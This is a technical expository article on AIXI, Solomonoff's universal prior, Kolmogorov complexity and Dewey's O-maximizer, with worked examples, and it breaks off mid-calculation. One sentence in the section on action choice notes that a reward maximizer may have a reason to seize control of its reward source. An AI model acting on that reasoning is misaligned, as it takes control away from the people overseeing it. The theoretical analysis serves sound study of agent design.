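# AIXI, Algorithmic Probability and O-Maximizers

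## Agents, histories and expected utility

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that can learn to act in any environment that a computer program could simulate. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, introduced it in 2000. The agent initially assumes only that some program describes its environment. It treats every such program as a hypothesis, gives shorter programs more weight, drops the programs that its experience contradicts, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward under those that remain. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, so AIXI serves as a theoretical limit rather than a design to implement. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, uses it as an upper bound on machine intelligence.

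In this definition, reward is a number the agent receives from outside. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed replacing it with a utility function that scores the agent's whole record of actions and observations, and he called the resulting agent an O-maximizer. Both agents choose by expected utility, so the theory has to specify where the probabilities and utilities come from. There has been a precise, though contestable, answer for the probabilities since the 1960s, but the source of the utilities is much less settled. In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter wrote in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that they seemed to be the first to rigorously define a general class of utility functions for AIXI.

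### Origins

Ray Solomonoff published a general method of prediction in 1964. It treats data as the output of an unknown program and favors short programs. The method only predicts, and its predictions don't affect later data. In 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined it with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions whose consequences unfold over time, which goes back to John von Neumann and Richard Bellman. Hutter first called the resulting agent AIξ, and published a book on it in 2005. Nick Hay's thesis *Optimal agents*, also from 2005, starts instead with what people want from a machine, expresses that as a utility function, and treats AIXI as one application of the resulting theory. Dewey's *Learning What to Value* followed in 2011. Its bibliography lists Hay's work under 2007, so later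 readers sometimes see it with that date.

That paper exists in two versions, which differ in length and content. A draft was circulating by 25 April 2011, when a newsgroup post by Tyler (2011), also titled *Learning What to Value*, gave its abstract and a link. The draft uses the word "O-maximizer" and compares several agent designs by the conditions each must meet to behave well. Curt Welch complained in the same newsgroup thread that Dewey had written a paper about reinforcement learning machines without using the term. The published chapter, *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011), criticizes reinforcement learning by name in its abstract and uses the full term "observation-utility maximizer". It takes up six pages in the proceedings of the AGI 2011 conference, held that August.

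### The loop of actions and percepts

All of these works share one framework, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, sets out step by step. Time runs in cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment responds with a percept $e_k$. The action might be a limb movement and the percept a camera image. The record of everything exchanged before cycle $k$ is the history:

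$$h_{<k} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{k-1} e_{k-1}$$

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. (Older papers, Dewey's among them, write $y$ for an action and $x$ for a percept. The letters $a$ and $e$ are the current usage.)

A policy specifies much more than a plan, because it covers every response the environment might have given. With two possible actions, two possible percepts and a life of three cycles, the agent has one possible situation in the first cycle, two in the second and four in the third. That makes seven decision points and $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies. With ten cycles, there are $2^{1023}$. Past actions don't add to the count, because a deterministic policy fixes them given the percepts.

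Most reinforcement learning theory assumes the Markov property, meaning that the present state of the environment contains everything relevant about the past. Hutter's framework does not make this assumption, so anything in the history may matter at any later time. This makes the framework very general, but it also makes learning harder to analyse, because the history keeps growing and the agent is never in the same situation twice.

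The framework makes the strong assumption that the agent is isolated from its environment except for the channel that carries actions and percepts, as Hay (2005) notes in a talk also titled *Optimal Agents*. But a physical machine's surroundings and its own actions can heat, damage or reprogram it.

### Reward, utility and expected utility

So far the agent and the environment are symmetric, each reading what the other writes, but reward breaks the symmetry. Hutter splits the percept into an ordinary observation $o_k$ and a real-valued reward $r_k$. The agent's task is to maximize the sum $r_1 + \dots + r_m$ over a lifetime of $m$ cycles. The rewards can be sparse. In chess, the agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. Hutter has rewards go only from the environment to the agent because humans will eventually be the environment, and "we want to dictate what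 is good and what is wrong". If the lifetime has no end, the sum may be infinite, and the usual fix is to multiply each reward by a factor that shrinks with time.

A utility function is more general. It assigns a number $U(w)$ to each outcome $w$, and an outcome can be whatever the designer cares about: the temperature of a room over time, say, or the state of the universe for the next $T$ years. When an action leads to several outcomes with different probabilities, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

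$$E[U \mid a] = \sum_w P(w \mid a)\, U(w)$$

Hay illustrates this with a robot that looks for a pet. Finding a turtle has utility 10, a cat 5, nothing 0 and a spider −10. The robot can choose between two actions. With the first, it finds a turtle with probability 0.6 and a spider with probability 0.4. With the second, it finds a cat with probability 0.8, nothing with 0.15 and a spider with 0.05.

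First action: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Second action: 0.8 × 5 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × (−10) = 3.5

The robot should take the second action, even though a turtle is the best thing it could find. The sizes of the utilities matter, not only their order. If a spider had utility −2 instead of −10, the ranking of the four outcomes would stay the same, but the first action would score 5.2 and the second 3.9, so the robot should take the first. A designer who knows which outcomes people prefer, but not by how much, therefore does not yet have a utility function that can determine risky choices.

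An agent that acts many times has to choose a policy, not a single action. For that case Hay derives an expected utility with three inputs: the utility function $U$, the probability of the next percept given the history and the latest action, and the probability that a given outcome really occurred given the complete history. In Hay's thermostat example, the outcome is the true temperature of the room at each moment, the percepts are thermometer readings, the actions switch a heater on or off, and the utility is minus the sum of squared deviations from the desired temperature. The third input is trivial if the thermometer is perfect, because the readings are then the true temperatures, but not if the thermometer is mounted right beside the heater. The agent can check its predictions of percepts against the percepts that follow, but it learns about the true temperature only through the readings,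 so errors in the third input can go uncorrected forever.

Reward maximization is the special case in which the outcome is the sequence of rewards and the utility is their sum. The third input is then unnecessary, because the history already contains the rewards. Hay objects that people rarely want a machine to receive large numbers for their own sake, so something outside the agent has to tie the numbers reliably to what people do want. Dewey's O-maximizer also does without the third input, but it receives no reward number. Its utility function applies to the history, which the agent has in full, and the designer chooses what in the history counts.

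### Programs and computable environments

An agent needs a set of hypotheses about the environment to assign a probability to the next percept. In AIXI, the hypotheses are programs. A program is a finite list of instructions, which can always be written as a string of zeros and ones. A Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, has a fixed table of rules and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A Turing machine may do only one job, such as adding numbers, but a universal Turing machine can reproduce the behaviour of any Turing machine when given a description of it as a program. An ordinary laptop is much like a universal Turing machine with limited memory.

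The program for a given job may be short on one universal machine and long on another, just as a task may take three lines in one programming language and thirty in another. But the difference is limited, because machine B can run any program written for machine A with an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter's length is the same for every program. Genewein and colleagues explain that theorists therefore often regard the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit, but add that it may matter in practice. For example, an interpreter of a few thousand bits adds very little to a program of a billion bits, but is much longer than a program of twenty bits.

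An environment is computable if some program can compute its percepts from the agent's actions. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes the standard model, in which the environment is a Turing machine that reads the agent's actions from an input tape, works on private tapes, and writes an observation and a reward on an output tape. In Hutter's version the agent is a second machine of the same kind, and each machine's output tape is the other's input tape. The agent writes $a_k$, the environment reads it and writes $e_k$, and only then does the agent read $e_k$ and begin the next cycle, so no percept can depend on a later action.

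A simple environment in the class is a light switch, a program that outputs 1 when the agent has pressed a button an odd number of times and 0 otherwise. Another is a chess opponent, a program that applies the rules, picks moves and gives a reward at the end of the game. The class also contains far more complex environments, whose rules may change over time and which may contain other intelligent beings, provided a computation can simulate them. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) includes noisy environments by treating each as a mixture of deterministic ones. Ten coin tosses, for example, become 1,024 equally likely programs, each with one sequence of results written into it. That the real world belongs to the class is a conjecture about physics. Genewein and colleagues call it widely accepted, but note that the physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that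 consciousness may involve physics no computer can reproduce.

### Why the agent needs a prior

If the agent knew which program $q$ its environment was running, it would need no probabilities. With finitely many actions and percepts and a finite lifetime, it could in principle try every policy against $q$ and keep the best. Hutter does not think much of this achievement, since the assumption of a completely known environment has "trivialized everything". One step towards realism is to give each program $q$ a probability $\mu(q)$. The value of a policy $p$ is then

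$$V^p_\mu = \sum_q \mu(q)\, V^{pq}$$

where $V^{pq}$ is the total reward that policy $p$ collects in environment $q$. The probabilities may describe real randomness in the environment, or they may describe the agent's ignorance of an environment that has no randomness in it at all. The formula is the same either way.

Someone still has to supply $\mu$, which experience alone cannot determine. Hutter uses the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16 as an example. Most people continue it with 25, the next square, but the formula $n^2 + (n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)$ produces the same four numbers and then 49. With a suitable multiplier on the second term, a formula of this kind can fit the first four numbers and continue with any fifth.

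For an agent this is a practical difficulty. Suppose it has pressed a button ten times and received a reward of 1 each time. One program says that the button always pays 1. Another says that it pays 1 for ten presses and −20 on the eleventh. If the second program has probability $w$ and the first has the rest, the expected reward of one more press is

$$(1-w) \times 1 + w \times (-20) = 1 - 21w$$

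Leaving the button alone yields 0, so the agent should press again only if $w$ is below 1/21, a little under 5 percent. The ten earlier presses don't help determine whether $w$ is below this threshold, because both programs predicted all ten correctly.

The prior is the set of weights that the agent gives to its hypotheses before it has any experience. After each percept, the agent updates these weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the percept, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. A deterministic program that predicted the percept wrongly gets a weight of zero. Two deterministic programs that have predicted every percept correctly keep the ratio of weights that the prior gave them, however long the history grows. If they disagree about what the next action will bring, the prior alone determines their relative weight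 in the agent's decision.

Hutter presents AIXI's prior as a compromise between Epicurus's principle of keeping every hypothesis consistent with the evidence and Ockham's principle of choosing the simplest. Solomonoff's rule keeps every consistent hypothesis but halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. If the clause about the eleventh press makes the second program ten bits longer than the first, then $w$ is 1/1025, and the agent presses the button.

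## How algorithmic probability weights interaction histories

Halving a program's weight for each additional bit makes sense only if the weights have a finite total. If every string of bits counted as a program, the total would be infinite, because the $2^L$ strings of length $L$, each with weight $2^{-L}$, would add up to 1 for every $L$. The theory therefore restricts which strings count as programs. The restriction is easiest to see in Solomonoff's original setting, where a machine only predicts, so this section starts there and adds the agent's actions later.

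### Summing over programs

A set of programs is prefix-free if no program in it is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set. Now suppose that someone picks bits by tossing a fair coin. The tosses begin with a particular program $p$ with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, where $\ell(p)$ is the program's length. They cannot begin with two different programs from the same prefix-free set, so these probabilities add up to at most 1:

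$$\sum_p 2^{-\ell(p)} \le 1$$

This is the Kraft inequality. For the four strings above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so no fifth program can be added.

Solomonoff's prior comes from the same coin tosses. The reference machine $U$ reads its input and writes its output strictly from left to right, and it may continue forever. (The technical name is a monotone machine.) With coin tosses as input, the prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with the string $x$:

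$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The star means that more output may follow $x$. The sum includes only minimal programs, those the machine has read to the end, and no further, when it writes the last symbol of $x$. For a given $x$, no minimal program is a prefix of another, so no sequence of coin tosses is counted twice. The predicted probability that $b$ follows $x$ is $M(xb)/M(x)$.

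The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. A string of one million ones has low complexity because a short program outputs it. Most strings have no such program. Fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs are shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of $n$ bits has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. No algorithm computes $K$ in general. One can run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest found so far that outputs $x$, but a shorter program that is still running might output $x$ later.

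The shortest program contributes $2^{-K(x)}$ to the sum, so $M(x)$ is at least that large. The other programs can together contribute more than the shortest. If the shortest program for $x$ has 10 bits and eight others have 12 bits, the eight together contribute twice as much as the shortest.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of program in this sum. A deterministic program fixes its output, while a sampler contains the code for a probability distribution and uses the rest of the input as random bits. The simplest sampler copies its remaining input to the output. If the copying instruction takes $c$ bits, every string of $n$ bits gets a weight of at least $2^{-c-n}$. This is how noise enters a sum over programs. For example, each of the 1,024 possible outcomes of ten coin tosses can be produced by the same copying instruction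 followed by a different ten bits.

### Adding actions

In AIXI's version, a program $q$ receives the agent's actions as a second input and writes percepts. Write $a_{1:k}$ for the first $k$ actions and $e_{1:k}$ for the first $k$ percepts. The weight of a history is the total weight of the programs that reproduce its percepts when given its actions:

$$\xi(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:k})=e_{1:k}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

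The double bar separates the percepts, which receive probabilities, from the actions, which are simply given.

The light-switch program from the previous section outputs 1 when the agent has pressed a button an odd number of times. If the agent presses, waits and presses again, and sees 1, 1, 0, this program reproduces the percepts and so contributes to the history's weight. A program that outputs 1, 1, 0 whatever the agent does also contributes. Had the agent waited in the first cycle, the light-switch program would have output 0 and the other program would still have output 1. Each program predicts percepts for every sequence of actions, but its predictions can be checked only for the sequence in the history.

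For any fixed sequence of actions, the weights of the possible percept sequences add up to at most 1. Adding over the actions as well can give a larger total. For example, it can approach 2 with two available actions and a single cycle. So $\xi$ is not a probability distribution over whole histories, and it does not predict what the agent will do.

One could also predict the actions by treating the whole history as one string and applying $M$ to it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses an agent that does this, called joint AIXI. This agent treats an action it is considering as evidence about the environment. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the agent presses a button with probability 0.9, and pressing it gives a reward of 1. Under the second, the agent presses the button with probability 0.1, and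 pressing it gives no reward. Before the agent decides, the probability that the button gives a reward is 0.5. Conditioning on a press raises this to 0.9 by Bayes' rule, although nobody has observed anything about the button. The prior $\xi$ avoids this because its hypotheses don't assign probabilities to actions.

Joint prediction can also interfere with learning. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which each percept repeats the action before it. For some infinite action sequences, the probability that the joint prior assigns to the whole sequence of correct percepts falls to zero. Under $\xi$, this probability stays above a fixed positive number because "repeat the action" is a short program. This worst-case result depends on action sequences that no algorithm can generate, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. They also show that rescaling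 the joint predictions to add up to 1 lets the agent learn every deterministic environment.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* for predicting actions too, so that an agent's own choices can count as evidence about other agents that run similar programs. Using $\xi$ rules this out. For AIXI, the more basic obstacle is that its policy is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so a prior that predicted its actions would have to predict something outside its set of hypotheses.

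### The prior as a mixture of environments

The second way to write the prior replaces individual programs with environments. An environment $\nu$ gives a probability to each possible percept, given the history and the latest action. The universal mixture is

$$\xi(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k})$$

The sum covers all lower semicomputable environments. An environment is lower semicomputable if some program can produce increasing estimates of its probabilities that approach the true values, even if the program gives no bound on the error of any estimate. $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest such program.

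Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, explain how the two forms relate in the passive case. Every working program for the universal machine consists of a code $I(i)$ that selects some machine $T_i$, followed by a program $p$ for that machine. The length of the whole is the sum of the two lengths, so one can collect all the programs that begin with the same code:

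$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))} \sum_{p\,:\,T_i(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The inner sum is the probability that machine $T_i$ outputs $x$ when fed with coin tosses. Each machine therefore acts as one hypothesis, with a weight set by the length of its code, and the sum over programs is a mixture of these hypotheses. Wood and colleagues also prove the converse, that every mixture with positive, lower semicomputable weights equals the program sum of some universal machine (leaving aside the empty string). On one fixed reference machine, the program sum and the mixture with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ agree only up to a constant factor, and the same is true of the interactive versions.

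The class has to include hypotheses whose probabilities do not add up to 1, because a program may write ten percepts and then run forever without writing an eleventh. Its weight counts towards the history of ten percepts but towards none of the continuations, so the continuations together weigh less than the history itself. A function with this gap is called a semimeasure.

Programs that stop producing percepts are hard to exclude because no algorithm can identify them all. For any computer program $P$, one can build an environment that writes one percept, runs $P$, and writes more percepts only after $P$ finishes. Deciding whether this environment keeps producing percepts requires deciding whether $P$ ever stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

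Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument shows that choosing a better list would not solve the problem. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version. Suppose a computable predictor eventually learned every computable sequence. We could then construct a sequence by computing its prediction at each step and choosing a symbol to which it gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it, so no computable predictor can be universal in this sense. In the early 1970s, Leonid Levin enlarged the class to the lower semicomputable semimeasures. An algorithm can list all of these, and their mixture also belongs to the class.

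A drawback of the enlargement is that predictions are not lower semicomputable, even though the weights $M(x)$ are. A prediction is a ratio of two such weights, and Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that these ratios lack the property. Successive approximations to a prediction may move up or down, with no guarantee at any stage of how close they are. Sterkenburg concludes that universal prediction methods do not exist and that Levin's construction only comes near to one. This counts against any plan to run the method, but much less against using it as an upper limit.

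The gap in the probabilities also never closes completely. For any string $x$ that $M$ might produce, some programs run another program until it has written as many symbols as $x$ has, and then stop. Wood and colleagues use these programs to show that the share of weight lost after $x$ is at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$, where $n$ is the length of $x$. This bound is larger when $n$ has a short description, as one million does, than for a typical number of the same size. Solomonoff proposed rescaling the predictions at each step so that they add up to 1. This keeps the properties that the error bounds below rely on, but the rescaled weights are no longer lower semicomputable. The interpretation of the missing probability starts to matter when an agent has to assign utilities to it.

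### One update, step by step

Suppose there are only three possible environments, with programs of 3, 5 and 6 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64, or 8, 2 and 1 parts in 64. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11. If the agent presses a button, the first environment returns percept 1 and the other two return percept 0, so the agent expects a 1 with probability 8/11, about 73 percent.

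The percept is 0. In Bayes' rule, dividing by the mixture's probability for the percept does the rescaling:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<k}\,a_k e_k) = w(\nu \mid h_{<k})\; \frac{\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}\,a_k)}{\xi(e_k \mid h_{<k}\,a_k)}$$

| Program length | Weight before | Probability of 0 | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 8/11 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 2/11 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 6 bits | 1/11 | 1 | 1/3 |

The first environment drops out, and the other two keep their ratio of 2 to 1.

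If the first environment had been noisy, predicting 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, it would have kept some weight. The weights after the percept would have been 4/19, 10/19 and 5/19, so the shortest program would have gone from having the largest weight to the smallest. A few more percepts of the same kind would have made its weight negligible.

The action $a_k$ appears in the formula only as a condition, so choosing it does not by itself change any weights. But it determines which predictions are compared with the percept. If all three environments predict 0 when the agent waits, waiting and seeing 0 leaves the weights at 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11.

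### Dominance and the bound on errors

The main results about the prior follow from one inequality. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and suppose it belongs to the class. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of the terms is $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu$. Dropping all the others can only make the sum smaller, so for every history

$$\xi(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k}) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\, \mu(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k})$$

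This property is called dominance, and it follows directly from dropping the other terms in the sum. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ may be tiny, but it stays constant as the history grows.

To turn dominance into a statement about errors, measure each prediction by its log loss, minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the percept that occurred. A percept with predicted probability 1 costs nothing, one with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and one with probability 1/4 costs two. The probability of a history is the product of the step-by-step probabilities, so the total loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole history. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

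$$-\log_2 \xi(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k}) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k}) + K(\mu)$$

Over any length of time, the agent's total loss is at most $K(\mu)$ bits more than that of a predictor that knew the true environment from the start.

Suppose the 5-bit program in the three-environment example is the true one. The agent gave the first percept a probability of 3/11, a loss of 1.87 bits. When the two remaining programs disagree, it gives the right answer a probability of 2/3, a loss of 0.58 bits. It makes no errors after that. The total loss is 2.46 bits, which is exactly $-\log_2(2/11)$, where 2/11 is the true program's starting weight. The unscaled weight of $2^{-5}$ would have guaranteed only a loss of at most 5 bits.

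In a deterministic environment the informed predictor has no loss, so the agent's lifetime loss is at most $K(\mu)$. Each time the agent gives the correct percept a probability of 1/2 or less, it loses at least one bit. If the environment has a program of 100 bits, this can happen at most 100 times, however long the agent lives. Another predictor can still do better than $\xi$ on a particular sequence. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a machine that writes only zeros predicts a sequence of zeros without loss, while a universal prior always loses something on it.

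If the environment is random, the agent can't predict each percept with certainty, but its probabilities can approach the true ones. For passive prediction of binary sequences, Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected sum of squared differences between the predicted and the true probabilities is finite, even over infinitely many steps. Hutter gives the bound as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}_\mu\!\left[\big(\xi(0 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + \text{constant}$$

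An infinite sum of squares is finite only if the terms shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The argument extends almost unchanged to the interactive prior, where Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators".

Hutter also derives a bound for decisions that depend on predictions but do not affect the sequence. If the informed predictor has an expected total loss of $L$, with a loss between 0 and 1 at each step, the universal predictor's is higher by at most

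$$2\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)}$$

For a distribution with a 100-bit program and an informed predictor that makes 10,000 errors, this bound allows about 1,800 additional errors. The additional errors approach zero as a share of all predictions as the number of predictions grows.

These bounds don't specify when the errors will occur. An environment can follow one simple rule for a million steps and then switch to another. The program for such an environment is short because "one million" has a short description, and the agent may well be confidently wrong at the switch. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter show that for a deterministic computable sequence, the probability given to a wrong symbol at step $t$ falls below $1/t$, except at a vanishing fraction of steps. Those exceptions can include all the switches. A predictor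 scored only on log loss can tolerate a few such errors, but for an agent, a single one could result in the −20 on the eleventh press of the button.

### Environments with continuous parameters

The bound in terms of $K(\mu)$ seems to fail for ordinary statistical problems. Suppose the environment tosses a coin whose bias is a real number between 0 and 1. Specifying the exact bias may take an enormous or even infinite number of bits. But a statistician with a thousand tosses needs only a rough estimate to predict well, and the prior should do no worse.

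Troiani and Murfet prove that it does no worse, for a broad class of models. In Bayesian statistics, the evidence $Z_n$ is the probability that a model gives to $n$ observations, averaged over all values of its parameters. It is an integral over a continuous space, whereas $M$ is a sum over programs. Troiani and Murfet connect the two by constructing a sampler. The sampler divides the parameter space into cells, picks one at random according to the model's prior, and draws an observation using the parameters at the cell's centre. It then keeps subdividing the chosen cell more finely, so that later observations come from more precise parameters. The probability that the sampler produces any given data set, of any size, is within a factor of $e^{\pi^2/6}$, about 5.2, of the evidence.

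The sampler is one fixed program, so it is one of the terms in $M$, and dominance applies to it. For $n$ independent observations from a source that meets certain regularity conditions, the total log loss of $M$ exceeds that of the model's best parameter setting by at most

$$\lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{bounded term}$$

The bounded term includes the bits needed to describe the model. The other terms count the bits needed to learn the parameters, which depend largely on the learning coefficient $\lambda$. Its multiplicity, $m$, usually makes only a small correction. In regular models $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, so with ten parameters, going from a thousand observations to a million adds about 50 bits, which is very little next to the size of the data.

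In singular models, where different parameter settings produce the same predictions, $\lambda$ can be smaller than in a regular model with the same number of parameters. Troiani and Murfet give an example with two parameters in which the probability of a 1 depends only on their sum. If the true sum lies strictly inside its range, $\lambda$ is 1/2, the same as for a regular model with one parameter.

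So the prior favors this geometric kind of simplicity as well as short code, at least in the sense that the bound is tighter for models with a low $\lambda$. But this is only an upper bound, and some other program may predict the same data with a much lower loss, in which case $M$'s predictions will follow that program's instead. Troiani and Murfet also consider only passive sequences, so the result does not yet cover environments that respond to actions.

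### Convergence along the agent's own path

Dominance holds for every sequence of actions, but an agent takes only one. Meulemans and colleagues state the convergence theorem for a fixed policy $\pi$ interacting with the true environment $\mu$. If $\xi$ combined with $\pi$ dominates $\mu$ combined with $\pi$, then their predictions for the entire future, not only for the next percept, converge with probability 1. Because both combinations contain the same $\pi$, the theorem covers only the histories that $\pi$ generates, not what would have happened under another policy.

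In the three-environment example, an agent that always waits predicts perfectly from the start, because all three programs predict 0 after waiting. For the same reason, the weights stay at 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11. The agent still predicts that a press would probably produce a 1. If the 5-bit program is the true one, that prediction is wrong, and the agent can correct it only by pressing.

The same applies to the estimated value of a policy, which is the reward an agent expects from it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that an agent's estimate of the value of the policy it follows converges to the true value, but notes that the agent need not learn the value of actions it doesn't take. Passive prediction avoids this problem because the sequence arrives regardless of what the predictor does. An agent, however, can predict accurately and still behave poorly, and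 whether it ever presses the button depends on how it plans.

### How much depends on the reference machine

All the program lengths so far are lengths on one particular machine. The invariance theorem makes the earlier point about interpreters precise. If machine $U$ needs an interpreter of $c$ bits to run programs written for machine $V$, then

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

The same argument works in the other direction with a different interpreter, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$. An additive constant in the exponent becomes a multiplicative factor in the prior, so $M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c} M_V(x)$. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, the two priors could differ by a factor of about $10^{301}$.

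Sterkenburg stresses that the order of the choices matters. If one fixes two machines first, the difference in complexity per symbol goes to zero as the sequence grows. But if the sequence comes first, one can choose machines that make the difference as large as one likes. For any string $x$, one can define a machine that writes $x$ when its first input bit is 1, and otherwise passes the rest of the input to $U$. On this machine $x$ has a one-bit program, and no other string's complexity rises by more than one bit. The invariance theorem still holds, because an interpreter for the new machine has to contain $x$.

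Small differences in program length between machines can reverse a prediction. Suppose that on another machine the three environments in the example have programs of 6, 5 and 3 bits instead of 3, 5 and 6. Their weights are then 1/11, 2/11 and 8/11, and the agent expects a 0 with probability 10/11 instead of a 1 with probability 8/11. If the data come from a computable distribution, the predictions of the two priors will converge with probability 1. Until then, the agents may act very differently, and some choices of machine do lasting harm.

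This weakens the common claim that the prior proves Ockham's principle. Sterkenburg argues that the convergence results depend only on dominance, which holds for any mixture that gives every hypothesis a positive weight. For example, one could number the environments in any computable order and give the $i$-th a weight of $1/(i(i+1))$. Sterkenburg's earlier paper, *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015), shows that replacing fair coin tosses with almost any other computable random source leads to the same class of priors, although the weights then no longer depend directly on program length.

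The objection is right about convergence in the limit, but simplicity still affects speed, because the bound on the total loss is minus the logarithm of the true environment's weight. The weights have a finite sum, so all but finitely many environments must have very small weights. Giving short programs more weight keeps the loss low in environments that have short programs. This helps only if the real environment has a short program on the chosen machine, which is an assumption about the world.

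*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (September 2026) tries to justify the prior while accepting this dependence. It favours hypotheses accessible from a particular "information vantage point", which it represents as a universal computer with an oracle, a source of answers that the computer can consult but may be unable to calculate. The paper proves that any other predictor can outperform Solomonoff induction from that vantage point only to the extent that it already contained information about the data. To do better by 50 bits, for example, it must have had about 50 bits of the answer built in. The prior is therefore hard to beat once a designer has chosen a vantage point, but two designers who choose different ones can each claim the same guarantee for different predictions.

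## How AIXI chooses actions, and what depends on the prior

AIXI looks ahead to the end of its lifetime, weights every possible future by the universal mixture $\xi$, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. With a lifetime of $m$ cycles, Hutter's rule for the action in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big(r_k + \dots + r_m\big)\; \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$$

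It is easiest to read this from the inside out, starting with one complete future, a particular sequence of actions and percepts up to cycle $m$. The sum $r_k + \dots + r_m$ is the reward the agent would collect in that future. The factor $\xi$ is the weight of the whole history up to that point, past cycles included, so programs that experience has contradicted contribute nothing. (Dividing by the weight of the actual history would give a proper expected value, but it would divide every action's score by the same number, so the rule leaves it out.)

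The sums and maxima work backwards from the last cycle. For each possible last action, the sum over $e_m$ averages over what the agent might perceive, and the maximum over $a_m$ picks the action with the best average. This gives a value to every situation the agent could face in cycle $m$. The next sum averages those values over the percepts of the cycle before, the next maximum picks that cycle's action, and so on back to the present. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax. With two actions, two percepts and ten cycles left, it covers $4^{10}$ futures, a little over a million.

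The alternation lets the agent base each action on the percepts it has already received. If all the maxima came first, the rule would find only the best fixed sequence of actions. Hutter proves that the alternating rule is equivalent to choosing among whole policies. In that form, the agent scores each policy $p$ by $\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)} V^{pq}$ over the programs $q$ that fit the history, then follows the policy with the highest score. Both forms count rewards the same way however they arise, which can give the agent a reason to seize control of their source.

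The main parameter left open is how far ahead the agent looks. Hutter notes that an agent that considers only the next reward would be very bad at chess, because the reward comes at the end of the game. One alternative to a fixed lifetime is a horizon that always stays $h$ cycles away. The agent may then revise its plan in every cycle, because a new cycle now falls within the horizon. Later papers mostly use a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 and multiply a reward $t$ cycles ahead by $\gamma^t$. For this case, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines an effective horizon as the number of cycles after which all remaining rewards together have less than a chosen share of the total weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a share of 1 percent, it is 459 cycles.

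### When exploring pays

Suppose three programs remain, again with weights 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11. The agent can take a safe action, which gives a reward of 0.5 in all three environments, or a risky one, which gives 0.2 in the first environment and 1 in the other two. A single trial of the risky action therefore reveals whether the agent is in the first environment.

With one cycle left, the risky action is worth

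$$\tfrac{8}{11} \times 0.2 + \tfrac{3}{11} \times 1 = 0.418$$

This is less than 0.5, so AIXI plays safe. With ten cycles left, playing safe throughout is worth 5. If AIXI tries the risky action first, it can decide afterwards what to do with the other nine cycles. In the first environment it gets 0.2 and then returns to the safe action, for a total of 0.2 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.7. In the other two it continues with the risky action and collects 10. The expected total is

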